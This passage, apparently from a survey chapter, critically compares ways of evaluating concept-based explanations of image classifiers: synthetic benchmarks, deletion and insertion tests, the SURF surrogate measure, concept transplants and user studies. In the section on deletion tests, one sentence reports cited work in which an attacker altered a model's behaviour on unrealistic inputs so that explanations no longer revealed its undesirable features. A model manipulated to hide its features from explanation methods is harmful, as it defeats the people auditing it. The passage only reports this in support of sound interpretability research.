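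The test checked whether a discovery method could find the five relevant shapes. For each concept a method had discovered, graduate students saw the ten image patches closest to it and chose the shape the patches had in common. Twenty students each judged two methods, so each method had only eight judges. With the method of Yeh and colleagues, all eight identified all five shapes. On average, judges identified 3.9 shapes with principal component analysis, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE that used square patches.

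An automatic score gave the same ranking. For each of the five relevant shapes, it measured how accurately the best-matching concept direction predicted whether a picture contained that shape. The averages over the five shapes were 0.98, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.74. Guessing would give about 0.5, since each shape appears in half the pictures.

Some of the other methods found the same shape twice, some mixed two shapes in one concept, and some returned a shape that had no effect on the labels. The last failure is expected of k-means and principal component analysis, because they ignore the output. The method of Yeh and colleagues searches for concepts that help recover the correct labels, and the right answers in the test were the shapes that affected those labels. The result is good evidence that the search works, but the comparison favours a method with that aim.

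### Scoring location and importance automatically

In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) evaluated their concept discovery method without human judges. The method describes each pixel by its activations in several layers and clusters these descriptions. They made six datasets of simple characters to test it and recorded which pixels belonged to each element. In one dataset, pictures of class A contain the letter "A", pictures of class B contain a "B", and pictures of both classes contain a plus sign that is irrelevant to the label.

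A program matches each discovered concept to the nearest element of the picture. It calls the concept aligned if that element is relevant to the label and close enough, and unaligned otherwise. One score measures how close the aligned concepts are to the relevant elements. The other, importance correctness, compares the importance $I_c$ that the method gave to the two groups:

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{aligned}}|I_c| - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unaligned}}|I_c|}{\max_c |I_c|}.$$

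The best possible score is 1, which means every aligned concept has the highest importance and every unaligned one has none. Posada-Moreno and colleagues repeated the test with five standard architectures and 20 random seeds, so the results don't depend on one lucky training run. ECLAD located concepts about as well as ACE and better than ConceptSHAP, and it scored their importance better than either method for most combinations of dataset and network. In one ResNet-34, ACE gave high importance to random patches of background.

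The formula assumes that the network uses every feature that the designers made relevant. But a network with two classes can detect only the "B" and output "A" whenever there is none. Suppose a method finds both letters in such a network and correctly gives the "B" an importance of 1 and the "A" an importance of 0. If all unaligned concepts also get 0, the method scores 0.5, while a method that wrongly gave both letters an importance of 1 would get a perfect score.

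Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the network learned the intended features, and that shortcuts can lower the score. They still fault ConceptSHAP for finding the "B" but not the "A" in the ResNet-34, although they note that the "B" alone is enough to preserve the network's accuracy. Missing the "A" is an error if an explanation should include every letter the network can represent, but it may not be one if the explanation should include only the letters the network needs for its output.

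### Two networks for the same pictures

An explanation method can seem to succeed by describing what is in a picture. Schrouff and colleagues guarded against this by training two networks on the same pictures, one to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones and the other to tell red bars from green. "Red" should matter only in the second network, so a method that only detects red bars would give "red" similar scores in both networks and fail the test.

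Schrouff and colleagues did the same with BAM, a more realistic dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of objects onto photographs of scenes. It has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 90,000 training images, balanced so that the scene gives no clue to the object. One network learned to classify the object and another the scene. They used versions of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 pre-trained on ImageNet, which are much closer to the networks in ordinary use than the small ones in most such tests.

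Schrouff and colleagues measured success with the model contrast score, which is a concept's score in the network that has to recognise it minus its score in the network for which it is irrelevant. If a method gives "dog" 0.9 in the object network and 0.85 in the scene network, the contrast is only 0.05, even if 0.9 looks plausible by itself. They report that averages of their integrated score matched the known answers better than TCAV scores did.

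When the data are balanced, the scene doesn't help predict the object, but this doesn't guarantee that the object network is completely insensitive to the scene. A network pre-trained on ImageNet may keep some response to backgrounds, too weak to change many labels but strong enough to affect a logit. A small non-zero score for an "irrelevant" concept could therefore be correct.

### Removing parts from artificial birds

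FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark, consists of computer-generated birds with five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail). A program can redraw the same bird without its beak to show how much the logit falls. This measures the beak's effect on the network itself instead of inferring it from the training data. Redrawing the bird also avoids the patch left by covering the beak in a photograph, which is unlike anything in the training data.

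Elisha and colleagues used the benchmark to test ConEx on a ResNet-50, with 500 images from 50 classes. The importance an explanation assigns to a part is the total attribution inside that part. The benchmark computes three scores from these totals.

**Correctness** compares the importance of the parts with the fall in the logit when each is removed. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two for image $n$, the score over $N$ images is

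$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

so an explanation unrelated to the network's behaviour scores about 0.5.

For **Completeness**, a part is important if it receives at least a preset share of the total attribution. Half of the score is the average of three checks: whether the important parts include a set that is enough to identify the class, whether the label stays the same when only the important parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. The other half measures how well the explanation avoids parts that don't matter.

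**Contrastivity** compares the explanations for two classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. The explanation for each class should give more importance to the pair that class shares with the bird than the other explanation does.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
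| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| AblationCAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx has the highest value in every column, but its correctness of 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between the importance of the parts and their measured effect. Grad-CAM's 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of 0.12. The completeness values are also less impressive than they look, because an explanation can score 0.5 without distinguishing between the parts. If it marks all five parts as important, it passes the first three checks whenever removing the whole bird changes the label, and fails the last check completely.

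All five competitors are heatmap methods, so the table doesn't show how ConEx compares with other concept methods. Elisha and colleagues also gave ConEx the benchmark's five parts as its concepts instead of letting it find its own, so the results test how ConEx locates and weights concepts but not how it discovers them. Having these parts probably helped ConEx, since the benchmark adds up attributions within them and the heatmap methods had no information about them. ConEx also weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is removed, which is close to what the correctness score measures.

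### Rules for the picture and rules for the network

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with known logical rules. The synthetic dataset has three classes, 16 concepts and six rules, which can require some concepts to be present and others absent. Each picture satisfies exactly one rule. The paper's method, FLUENT, combines the network's label with the outputs of separately trained concept detectors, allows for the error rates of both, and selects the rule with the most support.

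They applied it to 12 pre-trained networks, each with a new output layer for the three classes. With one vision transformer, FLUENT selected the correct rule for 96.7 per cent of 300 test pictures. A ResNet-50 labelled only 39.0 per cent of the pictures correctly, little better than guessing among three classes, but the class that belonged to the rule FLUENT selected was correct for 85.3 per cent. So for at least 46.3 per cent of the pictures, the selected rule belonged to the correct class but the network's label was wrong.

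A rule that leads to a different label can't be the reason for the label the network gave. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, and that their test doesn't rule out shortcuts in the background. The known rules determine each picture's correct label, so the test measures how well FLUENT describes pictures in an expert's terms. A test of explanations of the network would first have to show that the network's outputs follow the rules, including when someone adds or removes a concept.

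### From constructed pictures to ordinary photographs

An intervention that shows a part matters may not show which property of that part the network uses. The three tags in the experiment of De Santis and colleagues differed in colour as well as letter. A network could label every magenta square as "taxi" without recognising the shape of the "T", and the results would look the same. Similarly, if a network for FunnyBirds responds to blue anywhere on the bird, removing a blue wing will lower the logit. An explanation that highlights the wing then scores well on the benchmark, although "blue" would be more accurate. Testing this would require changing the colour and the shape separately.

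Most of these tests also use features in different places, such as a tag and a zebra, which a map can easily separate. "Striped" and "black and white" cover the same pixels of a zebra and usually occur together, so a method could pass every test with printed letters and still confuse the two. A channel in an ImageNet network, which has to recognise a thousand classes, may respond to several unrelated patterns. A network with six layers and three classes has much less need to share channels this way.

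Failures are therefore easier to interpret than successes. TCAV gave significant scores for colour in a network that classified bars perfectly by their orientation, which is a good reason to distrust its significant scores elsewhere. Visual-TCAV's success with printed letters is weaker evidence about how it will perform on ImageNet, where nobody knows in advance what the network uses. For their ImageNet networks, De Santis and colleagues instead weakened concepts in the activations and measured how far the class logit fell.

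## Tests by deletion and by reconstruction of the output

Researchers can test an explanation of a network's output even when nobody knows which features the network uses. If stripes contributed most to a zebra score, removing the stripes should lower the score more than removing anything else. A deletion test removes concepts one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the concepts in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion.

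Suppose a logit of 10 is the sum of three independent contributions of 6, 3 and 1. Deleting the concepts in this order leaves 4, 1 and 0, while the reverse order leaves 9, 6 and 0. Researchers usually summarise the curve of these values by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. The area depends only on the order, so an explanation that wrongly put the three importances at 100, 2 and 1 would still get the best possible score.

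### Pixels, strengths and weights

Researchers can delete a concept from the image, from the concept strengths inside the network, or from the network's weights. Kumar and Ahuja compared how the developers of five concept-discovery methods did this. One of the five, CDISCO, finds concepts with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis.

| Method | What the test changes | How | What it measures |
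|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Paints them grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Fills them in from their surroundings | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masks them inside the network | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Paints them grey | Number of classes that lose over 80 per cent of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Sets them to zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Concept strengths | Sets them to zero | Class logit |

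Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They masked (deletion) or restored (insertion) the concepts in each photograph in order of relevance and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in both tests. In the insertion test, however, its lead over MCD narrowed, and ACE's ranking was hardly better than a random one. ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts by their TCAV scores for the whole class, while the other two methods rank them separately for each photograph.

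ConEx has the best published results of this kind among the methods discussed here. Elisha and colleagues deleted and inserted concepts in 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the areas for a ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Concept insertion (higher is better) | Concept deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 43.7 | 11.3 |
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 |
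| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 |

ConEx also led on two other convolutional networks and two vision transformers. In a separate test, Elisha and colleagues deleted and inserted individual pixels in the order given by ConEx's combined heatmap. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion and 8.5 for deletion, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. The best competing heatmap method, iterated integrated attributions, scored 58.0 and 9.5.

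The lead over that competitor is small. A later comparison in the same paper, also with ImageNet and a ResNet-50, gives slightly different figures for the same methods, one of them by 0.5. ConEx also has an advantage by design, because the concept weights in its heatmap come from a small deletion experiment on the same image. When Elisha and colleagues replaced ConEx's relevance scores with Grad-CAM's, insertion was still 58.7 and deletion 8.9, far better than Grad-CAM alone. Some of this improvement may come from the deletion weights rather than from the concepts.

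### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use, partly because there is no agreed way to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Painting a zebra's flank grey removes everything there, not only the stripes, and leaves a grey patch in the shape of a flank. Grobrügge and colleagues note that many fill colours are not neutral for a network, and that filling a region from its surroundings can restore the information the test was meant to remove. Averaging the network's output over everything that could plausibly have been in the region instead is more accurate, but it requires a good model of natural images and a great deal of computation.

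The same problem arises inside the network. Take the two-channel layer from earlier, with a zebra logit of $2F_1 + F_2$, a "striped" direction of (1, 0.5) and a "black and white" direction of (0.5, 1). If both concepts have a strength of 1, the activations are (1.5, 1.5) and the logit is 4.5. There are at least two reasonable ways to delete "striped":

- Setting its strength to zero leaves only the "black and white" part, (0.5, 1), and the logit falls to 2.
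- Removing everything that points along the "striped" direction leaves (−0.3, 0.6), and the logit falls to 0.

The second deletion also removes most of "black and white", because the two directions overlap. The measured effect of deleting "striped" is therefore either 2.5 or 4.5, depending on which deletion is used, and the explanation does not determine which to use.

The other objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the network has seen. For example, an activation of −0.3 cannot occur after a ReLU. Training doesn't teach a network to respond sensibly to such inputs, so the output might fall because the input is unusual rather than because the concept is missing. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which an attacker changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. Explanations that relied on such inputs then no longer revealed the undesirable features the model used on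 real ones.

These objections are sound, but some deletion results are still informative. Deleting regions in a random order produces inputs about as strange as deleting them in ranked order, so a ranking that clearly beats random order must contain some information about what affects the output. The objections matter most when the methods being compared delete regions of different shapes. HU-MCD's concepts follow the outlines of objects, while MCD's follow a coarse grid, so a difference between their curves could come from the masks as well as the rankings.

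Unusual activations are also much less of a problem in the penultimate layer, because the logit depends on them by the same linear rule as on ordinary ones. But a deletion test adds little there, since a multiplication already gives each concept's contribution to the logit.

### Deleting concepts that the network computes with

In FaCT, the later layers receive only a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, so the network computes its output from the concept strengths. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether the contributions taken from this calculation rank the concepts correctly. They took eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes and deleted concepts in order of contribution, gradient or Sobol index. All three rankings used the same concepts, so differences in the results could only come from the rankings. Deleting by contribution lowered both the logit and the accuracy fastest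 in a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, and its advantage was largest in the earlier layers.

The competing methods were fairly weak, because a plain gradient ignores a concept's strength and the Sobol indices came from the reduced number of samples. The gradient multiplied by the strength would have been a harder test.

The lack of an agreed way to delete a concept matters much less here. Setting a concept's strength to zero removes one term from the sum that the later layers receive, and those layers have no other copy of the activations to use. "The network without this concept" therefore has an exact meaning, but it refers to only one entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. If two entries respond to yellow, deleting one does not show what the network would do without yellow.

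Unfamiliar inputs are also less of a problem, because the autoencoder keeps only 8 to 32 of its thousands of concept strengths at each position and sets the rest to zero. Deleting a few more concepts therefore produces activations that could plausibly belong to another image. The early part of the curve is the most trustworthy, since deleting nearly all the concepts no longer produces plausible activations.

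In an early layer of both networks, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to the few concepts that are active in every image, and they regard the collapse as a sign that the contributions identify what matters. But deletion sets a concept to zero, and the later layers have never received a zero for a concept that is always active, so the collapse could equally be a reaction to an impossible input. Their second test, which exempted these concepts from deletion, is more convincing. The sudden collapse disappeared, and the ranking by contribution still produced the steepest curves.

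### Computing the output from the explanation

A surrogate $s$ is a function that estimates the network's output $y(x)$ for an image $x$ from the explanation $E(x)$ alone, so it requires no altered inputs. The error is the average distance between $y(x)$ and $s(E(x))$ over many ordinary images. It depends on the choice of $s$ and of the distance, and developers have made very different choices.

ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts by means of a completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues define as

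$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{network}}$ is the network's accuracy and $A_{\text{chance}}$ the accuracy of guessing. To find $A_{\text{concepts}}$, Yeh and colleagues compute the dot product of the activations with each concept direction at every position and set small values to zero. They then train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn these numbers back into activations, and run the rest of the original network on the result. If accuracy is 90 per cent for the original network, 2 per cent for guessing and 79 per cent with the reconstructed activations, the completeness is 0.77/0.88, or 0.875.

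Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts rather than of each concept in it. In the earlier example, where the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, leaving out any one concept lowers the completeness from 1 to 0.

The weakness of this score is that the small trained network can combine the concept strengths in ways too complicated for anyone looking at the explanation to follow. Yeh and colleagues train the network to reconstruct activations rather than predict the label directly, so that the result depends on the architecture and weights of the model they want to explain, but this does not remove the weakness. A high score therefore shows that the information is present, but a person may still be unable to get it from the explanation.

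Zhang and colleagues' measure for ICE needs no training, because the activations rebuilt from the concepts go directly into the network's last layer. It reports the share of images whose top label is unchanged and the relative error in the logit of the correct class, $|y - \hat y|/|y|$.

Explanations usually include an importance for each concept, but neither measure can detect errors in these importances because neither surrogate uses them. Suppose an image has the embedding (2, 1), meaning the activations that enter the last layer, and the class has weights (3, 1). The output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A correct explanation would list two concepts with strengths 2 and 1 and importances 3 and 1. If the explanation instead gives importances 1 and 3, it wrongly describes the second concept as three times as important as the first. ICE's measure still reconstructs (2, 1) from the strengths, applies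 the network's weights and gets 7, an error of zero. A surrogate that multiplies each strength by its stated importance reveals the mistake, because it gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 instead of 7.

MCD and HU-MCD satisfy another kind of completeness, in which the contributions of all concepts and a leftover part add up exactly to the logit. The sum is exact even when most of the logit comes from the leftover, which the user never sees. In the earlier example, the activations (3, 4, 2) split into a wheel part (3, 4, 0) and a leftover (0, 0, 2). With class weights of (1, 1, 5), the wheel contributes 7 to the logit of 17 and the leftover contributes 10.

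Researchers usually evaluate sparse autoencoders by how closely they reproduce the activations. Kumar and Ahuja object that this reconstruction error has no clear relation to the error in the network's output. For example, if a logit has weights of (3, 1), a reconstruction error of length 0.5 changes the logit by 1.58 if it points along the weights, and not at all if it is perpendicular to them.

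*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) uses "surrogate" in a different sense, for an ensemble of decision trees that predicts how the scores for concepts such as blood vessels change when parts of a retinal scan are hidden. For one of two ways of extracting concepts, the trees accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance. This shows that the concept scores respond predictably to changes in the image, but not that any diagnosis depends on them, because the trees never predict a class.

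### A surrogate simple enough for a person

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a surrogate-based test. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances. The test should count errors on all classes, not only the predicted or correct one.

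Their own measure, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), follows the form of a network's last layer. The logit of class $i$ is the dot product of the embedding $h$ and the weights $f_i$, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant,

$$y_i = h \cdot f_i = \left(h \cdot \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\right)\lVert f_i\rVert,$$

which is a concept strength (the bracket) multiplied by an importance (the length of $f_i$). For the embedding (2, 1) and weights (3, 1), the strength is about 2.21 and the importance about 3.16, and their product is again 7. SURF puts the strengths $u_{i,k}$ and importances $\alpha_{i,k}$ from any explanation into the same form:

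$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,u_{i,k}.$$

Nothing in this surrogate needs training. Kumar and Ahuja then measure two errors over $N$ images and $C$ classes:

$$E_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_i |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad E_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|.$$

The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2, even though both rank the same class first. The two errors complement each other. Logits have no fixed scale, and their average error weights all classes equally, including the predicted one. Probabilities are easy to interpret but depend mostly on the leading class.

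### Explanations made worse on purpose

To compare the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja tested them on three explanations whose order of quality they knew. They used a ResNet-50 that they had retrained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a collection of labelled photographs. The best explanation was the network itself, expressed as one concept per class, with the direction and importance taken from the class's weights. For the second, they replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. For the third, they also replaced the directions with random ones. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score and the other two worse scores.

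The table shows how often each surrogate's top label agreed with the network's, followed by the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | ICE's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

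ICE's surrogate gives a perfect result for random importances, as the example with (1, 3) suggests. ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which has about a million trained parameters here, does badly on the perfect explanation and well on the completely random one. The good result is misleading, because the surrogate's average logit error was 168 on the random explanation and 2 on the perfect one. The probability error alone would not have shown this, which is a good reason to measure both.

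Of the three, only SURF detects the random importances. Its result in the middle row also shows that agreement on the top label can mean little, because the surrogate usually picked the right class but misplaced 86 per cent of the probability.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top label |
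|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about a fifth of the probability. ICE has a probability error of 0.628, which a check of only the top label would miss, because the top label agrees 98.9 per cent of the time. CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT did about as badly on both measures as the completely random explanation in the earlier check, which had a probability error of 0.883 and a logit error of 3.17.

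The ranking changed with the task. On a MobileNetV2 that detects facial attributes, MCD did better than the sparse autoencoder, with a logit error of 2.83 against 3.16 and an attribute accuracy of 96.6 per cent against 81.9. The accuracies of CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and CRAFT's was only 19.6 per cent.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes for the large errors. Most methods look for each class's concepts only in images of that class, so they describe other images poorly. Most also don't require the concepts to reproduce the logits, or do so only by using a residual that the explanation doesn't show. MCD and HU-MCD probably do better than the other class-specific methods because a subspace can hold more information than a single direction. A dictionary shared across classes does not guarantee a good result, since ConceptSHAP has one and still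 does poorly.

SURF also provides a less arbitrary way to choose the number of concepts. More concepts should make an explanation more faithful but harder to understand. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, adding concepts helped little and sometimes made an error worse. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which gives a natural point to stop adding concepts.

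HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD when both have few concepts, as in the table, but MCD overtakes it as the number of concepts grows. Grobrügge and colleagues' deletion test had suggested that HU-MCD had a general advantage. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests used different images and measured different things. Anyone choosing between the methods should first decide how many concepts the users can handle.

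### Limits of SURF

SURF applies only to the last layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. From any earlier layer, the path from concepts to logits is not linear, so a linear surrogate would have large errors even for an accurate description of the concepts. This seriously limits SURF's use with methods such as CRAFT, which also extract concepts from earlier layers.

The randomisation check is also weaker evidence for SURF than it appears. The perfect explanation consists of one direction and one importance per class, the same form as SURF's surrogate, so its error was certain to be zero. The check shows that SURF responds to damage to an explanation, but not that it would score a good explanation well if it took another form, such as one that describes how two concepts interact. The perfect explanation is also useless to people, because its only concept for "zebra" is the network's own zebra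 direction. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF together with a test of how well people understand the concepts.

Scoring class-specific concepts on all classes is harder to judge. To compute the probabilities for a photograph of a taxi, SURF has to build a zebra logit from concepts that ICE found only in pictures of zebras. This is defensible because the probability of "taxi" depends on every other logit, and an explanation of why the network chose one class over another has to cover both. But users would not normally be shown zebra concepts to explain a taxi. A high error may therefore mean that a method fails outside its intended use but explains the predicted class much better. Reporting errors separately for images of the concept's own class would help to show when this happens.

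SURF is also sensitive to the scale of the importances. Suppose the true logits are 9, 6 and 2, and an explanation gives every importance at half its correct size. The surrogate's logits are then 4.5, 3 and 1, and the probability error is 0.15, even though the relative importances are correct. This probably affects CRAFT, whose Sobol indices lie between 0 and 1 and are not designed to add up to a logit. CRAFT's results are consistent with this. Its surrogate usually found the right object but had almost the same probability error as the random explanation, as it would if it spread the probability nearly evenly over all classes. On the faces, strengths and importances that are never negative would push the surrogate towards marking every attribute as present, which could explain an accuracy far below chance. A poor SURF score shows that a person can't calculate the output from the explanation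 as it stands, but the ranking of the concepts may still be right.

### Moving concepts from one image to another

Another test replaces the concept strengths of one image with those of a second image and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, ran this test on a network that classifies face images as real or fake. They used the method from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. For each concept, this method finds a decoding direction, which detects the concept in the activations, and an encoding direction, which describes how the activations change when the concept is present.

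They chose 16 concepts in a late layer and split the activations of each picture into two parts, $X = X_{\text{base}} + S^\top u$. In the base, every concept detector is exactly at its threshold, so the concepts are neither clearly present nor clearly absent. The rest consists of the encoding directions $S$ multiplied by the picture's concept strengths $u$. For a source picture $s$ and a target picture $t$, they built

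$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{base},s} + S^\top u_t$$

and ran the remaining layers on it. If the strengths determine the label, the network should give the new activations the target's label. It did so in 87.34 per cent of cases.

Many matches could occur by chance, because about 78 per cent of the test pictures were fake. If the pairs were random and the network's outputs had the same proportions, a transplant with no effect would match the target in about 66 per cent of cases, and a network that always output "fake" would match it in 78 per cent. The result of 87 per cent is better than either, but only by about 21 and 9 percentage points. Pairs with one real and one fake picture would be the most informative, since the label has to change only in those pairs.

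Vanian and colleagues also took pictures that the network had misclassified and added or removed selected concepts to correct the label. This worked in 99.8 per cent of cases. But with only two labels and a free choice of concepts, a large enough change might correct the label in many directions, so it would be useful to compare the result with changes of the same size in random directions. They also chose the number of concepts partly by the results of these two tests, so both figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

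Transplanting does not require choosing a value to represent an absent concept, because all the strengths come from a real picture. It only partly avoids unfamiliar inputs, because strengths that are normal for one face may form an unusual combination with the base of another, for example if the two faces are turned in different directions.

The test also depends on the encoding directions being right, because they determine what the transplant adds to the activations. The method's developers checked these directions separately in two ordinary classifiers, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet. They started from pictures that contained a concept, repeatedly altered the pixels to strengthen the detector's response, and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. For about 90 per cent of the concepts, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the encoding direction, an angle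 of less than about 45 degrees. This is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but a transplant could still change other features along with the intended concept. The altered pictures were also highly artificial, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs in the deletion tests applies to this check too.

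## Tests with people

Deletion tests and SURF can be run without anyone looking at the explanation. Researchers need participants to find out whether an explanation means anything to people. They have tested whether participants can recognise the concepts, whether they can use the explanation to predict the model's output, and whether they make better decisions with it.

A person may be able to do one of these things and not the others. For example, a ranger who counts zebras with automatic cameras and a classifier might recognise a group of image patches as "stripes" but not know what label the classifier would give a striped tent. Even a ranger who correctly predicts "zebra" for the tent might not know which of ten thousand photographs to check by hand.

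Studies with people are much less common than tests of faithfulness. A survey of explainability papers from July 2026 found that 11 per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to have tested faithfulness.

### Matching concepts and finding intruders

Elisha and colleagues tested recognition with 58 people, comparing ConEx with ACE and MCD. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted, next to five groups of examples, each representing a different concept of the same class. They were asked to choose the group that matched the highlighted region, but if unsure, they could choose up to three groups or none. Everyone saw all three methods on each of five ImageNet classes, so differences between people can't explain the differences between methods.

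Participants also marked which concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words. The researchers turned the descriptions into word vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. Ideally, people use similar words for the same concept and different words for different ones.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Word similarity, same concept | Word similarity, different concepts |
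|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure. With ACE and MCD, the words two people chose for the same concept were hardly more alike than words chosen for different concepts, with the two similarities differing by less than 0.1.

The matching scores are harder to judge in absolute terms. With a single pick, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. But if an answer counted as correct whenever one of the picks was right, someone who always picked three groups at random would score 60 per cent, slightly more than ACE did. The study compared the methods only with each other, so it shows that ConEx's concepts were the easiest to match but not how any of the methods compared with chance.

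Participants recognised more of MCD's concepts than of ACE's, although the difference was not statistically significant. However, they matched far fewer of MCD's concepts. Evidently, people can see what a group of examples has in common without being able to find it in a new photograph. MCD's coarse blocks may have made the highlighted regions hard to interpret.

To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed people five image crops from one class, four from the same concept and one from a different concept, and asked them to find the intruder. Because all five came from one class, participants could not succeed just by noticing a different animal. Guessing would again be right 20 per cent of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time and the 37 lay people 61 per cent.

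The same test was also used to check whether CRAFT's recursive step, which splits a concept into sub-concepts, makes the groups more coherent. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent for the experts and 67 per cent for the lay people, but only the lay people's increase was significant, and only just (p = 0.043). When participants were asked whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or with the larger concept, about three quarters in both groups chose the sub-concept. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a sub-concept consists of crops with similar activations, so a crop taken from it will usually fit better there than in a broader collection.

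### Ratings with and without location maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable and consistent FaCT's concepts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer and 100 from a late one, and added 30 single channels per layer from a B-cos network for comparison. Each question showed the ten images that most activated a concept. In both layers, the volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels.

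The study also tested whether the location maps helped. Each FaCT concept appeared in two versions, one with maps and one with only the images, and no volunteer saw both. The maps raised the ratings on average, by about half a point for early-layer concepts. Ratings rose most for simple patterns, such as upward curves (2.5 points), probably because a curve in the corner of each of ten photographs is hard to notice without the maps.

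However, the average gain is probably an overestimate. The comparison that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. There were 460 questions and each volunteer answered 46, so each version of a concept had only about four ratings. Suppose a concept would average 3 among all possible raters, with or without a map, but the four people who see it without one happen to give it an average of 2. The comparison would then include it as a poor concept, and the four people who see it with the map would probably give it about 3. This would look like a one-point gain even though the map had no effect.

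A map can also correct a false impression. The instructions to the volunteers included a group of pictures that seemed to share the colour black, but the maps showed that the concept did not cover all the black regions. A lower rating given with the maps would have been better informed than a higher one given without them.

### A wrong explanation can be easy to recognise

An explanation can do well on all of these tasks even if its concepts have no effect on the network's output. Take the earlier example of a network that outputs "zebra" for any photograph with dry grass. Suppose a program ignores the network, outlines the stripes, manes and ears in zebra photographs, and presents these as the network's concepts. Participants would match stripes with stripes almost every time, describe them in the same words, spot every intruder and give high ratings, even though the explanation would be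 false because the network responds to the grass.

A faithful explanation of the same network might do worse because people would find its examples harder to match and name. The examples would show grass, perhaps mixed with straw and sand in varying light.

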